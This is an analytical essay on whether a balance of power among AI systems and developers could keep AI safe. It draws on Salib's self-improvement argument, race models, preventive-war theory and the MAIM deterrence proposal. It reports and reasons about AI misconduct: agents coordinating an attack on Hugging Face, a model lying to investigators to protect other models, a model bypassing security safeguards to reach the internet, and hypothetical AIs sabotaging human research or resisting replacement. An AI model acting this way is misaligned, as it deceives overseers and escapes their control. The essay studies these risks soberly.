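Salib considers Gans's assumptions too strong. Salib's own argument also covers retraining and copying, and it allows for an AI that eventually learns to align its successor. A limitation that matters more for a balance of power is that Gans's model contains only one AI and rules out coalitions, so the AI never has to consider whether a rival will take the risk first.

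### Which ability comes first

According to Salib, whether an AI would choose to improve itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning its successor with its own goals. It could acquire them in six different orders.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Salib's first rating of the danger to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
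| Improve, align, see | Improves without ever stopping | High |
| See, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See, align, improve | Waits until it has learned both to align and to improve | Low |
| Align, see, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AI systems are by far most likely to gain abilities in the order "see, improve, align". He assumes that their general ability grows fairly continuously, so they usually solve easy problems before hard ones. To see the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it has to understand this and also do frontier machine learning research. Aligning a successor is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable unaligned system than a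 capable aligned one. A search for an aligned system will probably turn up several unaligned ones first.

Human abilities fit this ranking. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Salib was writing, could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

Salib adds that if he is wrong about the order, and AIs usually learn to align successors before they can improve themselves, the reason might be good news. Alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI, which humans can already do, so humans should be about to solve it. This argument assumes that alignment is equally hard for humans and AIs. An AI with a simple goal might pass it on more easily than humans can specify everything they value, and an AI that has solved alignment for itself has not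 necessarily helped humans. Salib would answer that the goals AIs pick up in training are unlikely to be simple, or even readable by the AI itself.

An AI may also see the risk in building a successor and still take it. Suppose the AI can achieve 1 unit of its goal by staying as it is. A successor would achieve *g* units if it shared the goal, which has probability *a*, and nothing otherwise. Building the successor achieves *ag* units on average, so the AI does better by building it whenever *ag* is greater than 1. If the successor would be ten times as effective, the AI does better by building it as long as the chance that it shares the goal is above 10%.

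Staying as it is may also be dangerous for the AI. Suppose there is a 70% chance that its developer will soon replace it with a model that does not share its goal. Staying is then worth only 0.3 units, and a successor that is twice as effective is worth building if *a* is above 15%. Salib notes that developers stop running obsolete models, but he uses this to explain why AIs would oppose human progress in AI. It seems at least as good a reason for an AI to risk building its own successor.

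### The predicted plateau

Salib predicts from his preferred order that progress should plateau for a time once AIs can do cognitive work about as well as an average person, "at least if AIs have their way". Such AIs would understand the risk of building something stronger but could not yet remove that risk. Humans would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

AI progress had not plateaued by October 2026. METR's task-length estimates had risen steeply, and OpenAI had announced its automated research intern. In August 2026 METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that she still expected "extremely rapid advances" over the following six months, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

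Salib can reply that humans directed this progress, while his prediction concerns what AIs would choose. In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), he said that developers were deliberately building systems that would be good at improving AI. If an AI improves other AIs only as a tool, with no awareness of its own goals, he does not count that as self-improvement, though he calls such tools a serious danger.

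But this defence makes the prediction much less reassuring, because if humans keep pushing AI development forward, they don't get the extra time to solve alignment, whatever the AIs would prefer. The research intern is also an awkward case for the theory, because an AI that helps with AI research is helping to build its own successors. If today's models see that as a threat and resist, they haven't resisted enough to slow progress visibly. They may be too weak to resist, they may lack stable goals that a successor could threaten, or they may not mind. Only the last possibility would count directly against Salib's first claim.

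### Restraint as a stag hunt

Even if every AI would prefer that none of them improve, each might improve itself out of fear that the others will. AI developers often describe their own race this way. Salib thinks AIs could be better than humans at avoiding such a race.

He suggests in a footnote that the situation may be a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too. The footnote contains no numbers. Suppose two AIs each choose between restraint and improvement, with the following payoffs for each.

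| | The other AI restrains | The other AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Improve** | 3 | 2 |

If two rival AIs both refrain from improving themselves, they stay equally powerful and keep their goals. If both improve, they stay equally powerful, but each has a successor it can't fully trust. If only one improves, it becomes more powerful than its rival but can't fully trust its successor either, and the one that held back is at its rival's mercy.

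Let *p* be the probability that the other AI restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* and improvement is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint pays only if

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, *p* ≥ 2/3.

There are two stable outcomes, one in which both AIs hold back from improving themselves and one in which both improve. Which one happens depends on what each AI expects the other to do. An AI that thinks its rival is 60% likely to hold back should improve itself, even though it would much prefer that neither did.

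If the payoff for improving alone rises from 3 to 5, each AI does better by improving whatever the other does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if the other doesn't improve, and 2 rather than 0 if the other does. Both therefore improve and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if neither had improved. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence that the other AI won't improve doesn't help, because it only makes improving alone look more attractive.

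The payoff for improving alone depends largely on how well an AI can align its successor. Suppose that getting ahead is worth 10 with a loyal successor and nothing with a disloyal one. A 30% chance of loyalty then gives the original payoff of 3, and a 50% chance gives 5. If the other payoffs stay the same, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of loyalty passes 40%. So restraint may last only while AIs are bad at aligning their successors. An AI that secretly got better at it would have a strong incentive to hide this and improve itself.

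A larger group makes restraint harder even in the stag hunt. Suppose there are ten AIs, and a single improver is enough to reduce everyone who restrains to 0. An AI that improves gets 3 if the other nine all restrain and 2 otherwise. Restraint now pays only if the probability that *all nine* others restrain is at least 2/3. If they decide independently and each restrains with probability *q*, this means

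*q*⁹ ≥ 2/3, that is, *q* ≥ 0.956.

| Number of AIs | How likely each of the others must be to restrain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 81.6% |
| 5 | 90.4% |
| 7 | 93.5% |
| 10 | 95.6% |
| 100 | 99.6% |

### Reasons to expect restraint

Salib is optimistic partly because AIs might let each other read their code. An AI could then follow the rule "hold back if the other's code shows that it will hold back, and otherwise improve". If both follow it and can check that the code they see is the code that is running, neither can improve while the other holds back, and restraint works even in the prisoner's dilemma. Salib concedes that reading another AI's code may be hard. This also seems to be much the same problem that made AIs afraid of their successors. An AI that could read a rival's goals could probably read its successor's too, and would then have less reason to hold back. The arrangement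 could still work if AIs can tell whether a rival is training a successor more easily than they can tell what the rival wants.

Identical copies have another way to coordinate. If an AI knows that its opponent is an exact copy in the same position, it can expect the copy to reach the same decision. Both then get 4 if they refrain from improving and 2 if they improve, so restraint is better in either game. Some decision theorists would object that the AI's choice does not cause the copy's, so it should still improve in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if the reasoning is sound, it would not cover the AIs of rival developers, which would not be exact copies. And if copies can rely on each other, making more of them looks like a safe way to grow, contrary to what Salib said about copies competing.

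He also expects few AIs at first. The earliest AI able to improve itself would have no others to coordinate with, and he imagines "three or five or seven" following it. According to the table, groups of that size need a lot of confidence in each other, but perhaps not an impossible amount. Relying on small numbers fits poorly with the balance-of-power argument, though, because its supporters want many AIs with many owners so that a few bad ones don't matter. Those are the conditions in which one bad AI is most likely to end everyone's restraint.

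Even if every existing AI holds back, human developers can still produce a stronger model. Suppose the ten AIs trust each other completely, and a stronger human-built model would leave them as badly off as an improved rival would. By the same arithmetic, restraint is the better choice for them only if humans are at least two-thirds likely to stop. Humans racing each other don't look that likely to stop, and a cautious developer may not be able to change that. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025) presents a later model in which an organisation with socially minded funders cannot minimise the harm from AI that for-profit firms release.

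Salib replies that AIs might cooperate to hold humans back too, by quietly sabotaging their research. He presents this as a way AIs could stop humans from destroying themselves.

### Whom the cooperation would benefit

AIs that sabotaged human research for this reason would be protecting their own goals, and humans would benefit only as long as those goals happened to coincide with human interests. The pause would end when somebody solved alignment. If an AI solved it first, it could build successors loyal to itself and improve as far as it liked. In the interview by Rozenshtein and colleagues, Salib accepts that an AI slightly smarter than people might solve the problem before they do. He thinks humans would have a better chance of noticing and stopping a system near their own level, but he doesn't guarantee that they would.

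Cooperation among AIs is also a problem for anyone who expects them to check one another. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that in August 2026 METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. This finding suggests that similar agents may cooperate instead of restraining each other. Mother Jones reports that Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at Anthropic, was struck by how far the agents put collective efforts ahead of individual goals, and wrote that some even accepted "rational sacrifice".

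These agents all belonged to one developer and were taking the same kind of test, so they had less to quarrel about than AIs with different owners would. The aftermath also gives some evidence that AIs don't always side with each other. METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and did not notice it lying to protect the other models, though they were not confident that they would have caught it. Whether an AI joins an attack or helps humans investigate one may depend more on its job at the time than on any general tendency to side with or against other AIs. Readable code and identical copies would help AIs form an alliance against an attacker, but would help them just as much to attack together.

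## AI developers racing at nearly equal capability

AI companies are the closest observable example of near-equal agents that become more capable because their rivals do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each risk falling behind if they stop building stronger models. So far they have kept up with one another, as the balance-of-power argument requires. It is harder to judge whether the risk from this race has been acceptable, because a company can save time by skipping safety work, and everyone else then shares the risk.

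### How close the developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes of lead up to June 2026. The models that have led since GPT-4 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. Some of them overtook the previous leader by less than the margin of error, so the leads would be somewhat longer if Epoch counted only clear changes. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have led for longer than its successors both because it was unusual at its launch and because competition has since become fiercer.

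In many of these changes, a company beat its own record. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI built ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. OpenAI led three times, for about six or seven months each, while Google's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days.

A better measure of closeness is how long rivals take to match a model. After OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, an Anthropic model came within a tenth of a point of its score in eight weeks, but no rival scored higher for four months. Rivals took three months to pass GPT-5.4 Pro and just under seven weeks to pass GPT-5.5 Pro.

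Other developers are further behind. Between January and May 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, or six months on a stricter test of catching up. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

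These figures are rough estimates of the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality. A leader whose nearest rival is seven weeks behind wins outright only if it can prepare a decisive attack within seven weeks plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A small lead could grow quickly if the leader's AI made its research much faster than everyone else's. The highest score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the leading company doubled that pace and the rest kept to it, its lead would grow by about 14 points in a year. By comparison, the average gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 was 8 points.

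AI now does a lot of the work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Epoch AI found that contributors to the code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

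Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress due to AI. The two findings are compatible. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI now saves them 80% of that time. The same work then takes 60% as long, so they work about 1.67 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because somebody has to check the code and experiments still wait for computing power.

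AI can do more without help where a program can score each attempt. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits by repeatedly proposing a design and getting a score from an automated evaluator, with no human input between rounds. Some of its designs improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more. If more AI research worked this way, it could go much faster, but the leader's rivals would have similar tools.

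### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which near-equality has its own drawback. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

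A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team is indifferent when

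*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), that is, *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would do better by undercutting it.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Suppose the leader starts with complete safety. The second team can win by choosing a safety of 0.89, so the leader drops to 0.98. The second team then drops to 0.87, and so on, until its safety is 0 and the leader's is 0.1. If enmity is 0.5, the second team stops undercutting once the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

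In the model, a smaller lead makes the winner less safe, and exactly equal teams that mind losing at all take no precautions. This is awkward for the balance-of-power argument, which depends on leads being small.

Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. The paper also covers races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

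| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The race is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position gains only a small chance of winning by cutting its precautions, and it makes its AI more dangerous in all the cases where it would have won anyway. When teams do know something, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. If teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak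 team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

AI companies in 2026 are fairly close to the case where every developer's capability is public, since outsiders test each new model soon after its release. An unreleased model can still be more capable than other companies expect.

### How far the model fits AI companies

The model measures capability and safety in the same units, which are easiest to picture as time. Suppose complete precautions would delay a project by a year, and the leader is seven weeks ahead. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 7/52, or about 13%. Nobody knows how long complete precautions would take, or whether any amount of time would be enough, so these figures are only illustrative.

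The trade-off between safety and speed in the model by Armstrong and colleagues is also too simple. In a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader observed that developers have a reason to make AI safe in some respects because it has to work in the real world. For example, a customer who wants an agent to book flights does not want it to break into the airline's computers. Companies therefore have reason to prevent failures that customers notice, but less reason to prevent those that appear only when a much stronger system has the chance to do serious harm. The discussion also included a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model.

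A more basic difference is that the mathematical model has one race and one winner. Real companies release a series of AI systems, and a company that loses the lead in April can regain it in June. Losing a round therefore does less harm to a company than losing the whole race would, so companies can be more cautious than the formula implies. This reason for caution disappears if they come to believe that the next round is decisive, perhaps because the winner's AI will speed up its own development.

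The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and a company in fifth place can have such an accident too.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other team. Real enmities probably vary a lot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he would presumably rather lose to OpenAI than to an authoritarian state.

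### What companies do with a lead

Anthropic's policy has moved towards the model's formula, in which a developer's lead allows it to take precautions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires for stronger models, and used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

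Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June that year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The sacrifice was real but limited, because a company that keeps a model off the market can still use it to build the next one. A delayed release therefore does not necessarily slow self-improvement.

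Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. A conditional promise is still the sensible one to make in a stag hunt, where cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate too. But developers need some way to check what their rivals are doing.

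### Pauses and promises in the summer and autumn of 2026

In July, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluators, the one step that does not depend on others.

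Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed almost at once that frontier AI development needed pacing. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, supported the idea, and President Trump was sceptical, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language account of the dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, does not think the industry needs to slow down. His company, which makes chips, would get fewer orders if it did. Mark Zuckerberg also implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported in September, although Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

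OpenAI stopped some of its work, but only after things had gone wrong. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models and said that this hurt its competitive position, Business Standard reports. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

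On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press described it in a headline as an agreement to "self-police".

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's next delay is the best example of a company holding back without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would take.

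Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted on LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A commenter there pointed out that the delay was only one of several sacrifices. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances the frontier to safety-related projects.

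Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because, as Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts. Its author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

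The delay may also hurt Anthropic less than it seems to. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, although Amodei says he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with security by January. Better security is partly in Anthropic's own interest, since a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once. Investors were not alarmed. UA.News reports that the shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, though some funds had to buy because an index provider was adding the company that day.

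There is some evidence that AI companies can hold back while competing. Companies have delayed releases and training without every rival doing the same, and at least two say they gave something up by doing so. But most of the pauses followed an incident, and they have generally lasted weeks. The longest was Anthropic's four-month hold on Mythos, when Anthropic thought it was months ahead. None of this is good evidence that a company would hold back for a year while its rivals continued.

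### Why the companies now ask for rules

Anthropic's new waiting period shows how little a company can do alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The median leading model has stayed on top for about 49 days, so if one company waited 60 days on its own, another model would often overtake its model before the wait ended. Under a legal requirement, the companies covered would all have to wait, so none would lose its place to another by doing so.

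Even the 14-day figure depends on the company's judgement, because it has to decide which research counts as safety work. Better monitoring of a model, for example, may also make it more useful for long tasks.

OpenAI made a similar case for common rules on the same day. In an essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for a limit on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human capability. The limit could rise as safeguards improve. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also called for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer to test their systems are not at a disadvantage. OpenAI proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their models hard to compare. OpenAI did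 not say what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

Better public measurements of AI capability could do harm if no rules follow. In the race model, teams usually take more risks when they know exactly how close their rivals are. But a regulator needs the same information to enforce a limit.

The companies cannot easily replace the law with a private agreement, because competition authorities might treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks a slower race would suit the companies financially because each stronger model costs so much more than the last, which gives some reason to doubt their motives. But that financial interest would also give them a reason to support rules that bind their rivals, and those rules could still reduce the danger.

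American law would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. In the race model, if complete precautions took five years and the lead were seven months, a leader with an enmity of 1 could reach a safety level of about 12%. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement.

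If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to continue as slowly as they could without losing, and the United States to look for ways to slow China down.

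## Stopping a rival before it becomes too strong

An agent that lacks the resources to keep up with a rival can try to stop the rival from growing. The best time to do so is early, while the two are still about equal. An agent that expects to fall far behind may prefer an even fight now to a much weaker position later, despite the balance-of-power argument that nobody gains by attacking a near-equal.

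### Why the weakening side attacks

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some way to divide them that both prefer to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that they hide their strength and bluff, so they disagree about who would win. Another is the commitment problem, in which nobody can hold a side that is growing stronger to a promise of later restraint.

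Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave a general condition for when this leads to war. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize that yields 1 unit each period. Each period counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war decides who holds the prize for good and costs each side 1. The declining side would win with probability 0.5 today, but only 0.2 from tomorrow on. If it fights today, it expects

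0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

If it waits, the most it can get today is the entire prize, worth 1. From tomorrow the rising side can expect 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it will not accept less than 7 in any deal. That leaves at most 3 for the declining side, and peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

The declining side attacks, even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. Each side expects 4 from a war today, for a total of 8, while an even split would have given them 5 each.

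The figure of 3.7 is a best case, because it assumes that the rising side gives away as much as it credibly can. In Fearon's version, the rising side takes as much as it can once it is strong. The declining side is left with only what it could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so peace is worth at most 1.9 to it. Fearon points out that the declining side may fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

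Powell's condition implies that shifts in power are dangerous when they are large and rapid. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.25, peace could be worth 4.15 to it, and it would not attack. Peace is also possible if its chance falls to 0.2 over three periods, passing through 0.4 and 0.3. The rising side can then hand over the whole prize while it grows stronger, which makes peace worth up to 4.9 to the declining side.

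So a rising side may do better by limiting its own growth. In the example, if the rising side grows at full speed, it brings on a war that is worth 4 to it. If it stops while its rival still has a 0.25 chance of winning, it can keep the peace and get nearly 6. Fearon finds something similar in classical European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack.

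Small shifts in power are also dangerous when each side would lose little by fighting. If fighting lowered each side's payoff by 1.2, the declining side would get 3.8 by fighting and up to 3.88 by waiting, so peace would be possible. If fighting lowered each payoff by 0.1, the declining side would attack even if its chance of winning were about to fall only from 0.5 to 0.4.

Powell also describes how an expensive race can end in an attack even if neither side is falling behind. Suppose the two sides stay equal forever and each gets half the prize, a share worth 5. If staying equal costs each side 0.15 a period, for a total of 1.5, peace is worth only 3.5 to each. Each would do better to fight once and get 4, provided the winner can then stop spending.

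Historical evidence suggests that fear of a rival's growth is usually one cause of war among several. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but Fearon does not think this fear alone explains 1914. German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army made them more willing to risk war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

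### Humans as the declining side

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to conflict between people and AI. It considers AI systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and are about as powerful as people. Much weaker systems could not fight a war, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

He gives three reasons to expect the balance to shift towards the AIs. More data and computing power improve AI predictably, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. The last two worry him most, because they could shift the balance quickly or in large jumps. People would then have a reason to attack while they could still win, and the AIs could foresee this and strike first.

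Some of the agreements that might prevent such a war would change the balance of power. Goldstein's main example is an AI's right to improve itself. If people allow a little improvement, they face a slightly stronger AI in the next negotiation. An off-switch creates the reverse problem, because an AI that accepts one is weaker in every later dispute. He concludes that there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement.

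This may be too pessimistic. Fearon found that bargaining over strategic territory fails only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in the odds of victory. By the same reasoning, people and AIs could agree on small steps of improvement and adjust the terms after each one. But they would need to measure each step, and Goldstein thinks it is unusually hard to tell how well an AI would do in a conflict. He therefore suggests better tests, limits on how fast capability grows, and a ban on AIs improving AIs. He also suggests trade between people and AIs, which would give both more to lose from war.

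Goldstein allows for civil war and for scattered groups of AIs, but his basic model has two sides, each making one decision. People do not act as one side, because the companies and governments that own the strongest AIs expect to gain from their growth. A government that limited its own AIs would also have to worry about other governments that did not.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The same fear could therefore lead states to attack one another. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, is the best-known proposal for managing it. They expect that no major power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival could use such an AI to dominate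 everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI must expect others to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has little reason to start. The possible attacks escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or a model's weights. Next come open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, then physical strikes on the data centre, and finally threats against other things the rival values.

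Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default and only needs to be maintained. It works only if states can see what their rivals are building, recognise when a project has become dangerous, and sabotage it successfully without starting a wider war.

Sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a state that expects a large prize. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The project is worth starting unless rivals have more than a 90% chance of stopping it. If they notice it 90% of the time, and their sabotage then works 90% of the time, they stop it only 81% of the time. To deter the state, they would also have to impose a penalty of more than about 11 whenever they stop the project. This may be why the ladder includes threats against other assets, but carrying them out is the most likely way to start a war.

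### Seeing the project and recognising the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from AI, connects the idea to an earlier proposal by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a 2023 TIME article, he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI that member countries would enforce by airstrike if necessary. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, this kind of enforcement relies on the assumption that outsiders can detect some level of AI progress at which stopping a project would prevent smarter-than-human AI.

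It is hard to say when a rival becomes too strong. The most natural threshold is AI that improves AI without human help, because that could shift power fastest. But companies are approaching this threshold gradually. A rival government that knew how much of Anthropic's code was written by Anthropic's models could take this as a warning, or could decide that nothing decisive had happened. The government may lose its chance to act if it waits for clearer evidence, but by acting early it may attack a project that was never a bid for dominance.

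A limit on computing power would be easier to monitor, since large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity. But better software reduces the computing power needed for a given ability. If it cuts that requirement by two-thirds each year, then after two years a project needs only a ninth as much and could stay far below the limit. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress as a central objection to MAIM.

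Hendrycks and colleagues rely partly on spying, and think a single unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone could expose most companies' projects. They also suggest having an AI inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden system, which would protect the rival's other secrets. Spying is probably realistic today, though companies can improve their security. Inspection would require both governments to trust the inspecting AI, which would be hardest when each most suspected the other's AI.

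False alarms become a serious problem when there are more than two rivals. Suppose ten rivals independently watch a harmless project, and each has a 5% chance in a given year of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. The chance that at least one makes this mistake that year is about 40%. More observers also make a real bid harder to hide, but many near-equal agents would need better evidence than two would to avoid false alarms.

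### Whether sabotage would work

A state could try to protect its project by putting data centres underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, cost far more, and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal employees. Rivals could also sabotage the data centres before they were finished.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that hardening would make a project safe. Hardening would also recreate the commitment problem. Rivals who see a half-built shelter know that their chance of stopping the project is about to fall, which gives them a reason to attack before the shelter is finished. The three authors favour formal understandings not to build such fortifications, but those would again need inspection.

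Sabotage would also be harder if developers could train a model across many smaller sites, because rivals would have to find and hit more targets. Dispersal protects better against missiles than against hackers, since corrupted data or code could still affect the whole project wherever it ran. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, would instead concentrate most frontier computing in a few secure facilities. An international body and individual states would monitor these facilities and step in when a system passed an agreed threshold, which they could adjust over time. This would make sabotage almost unnecessary, but states would first have to hand over their best hardware.

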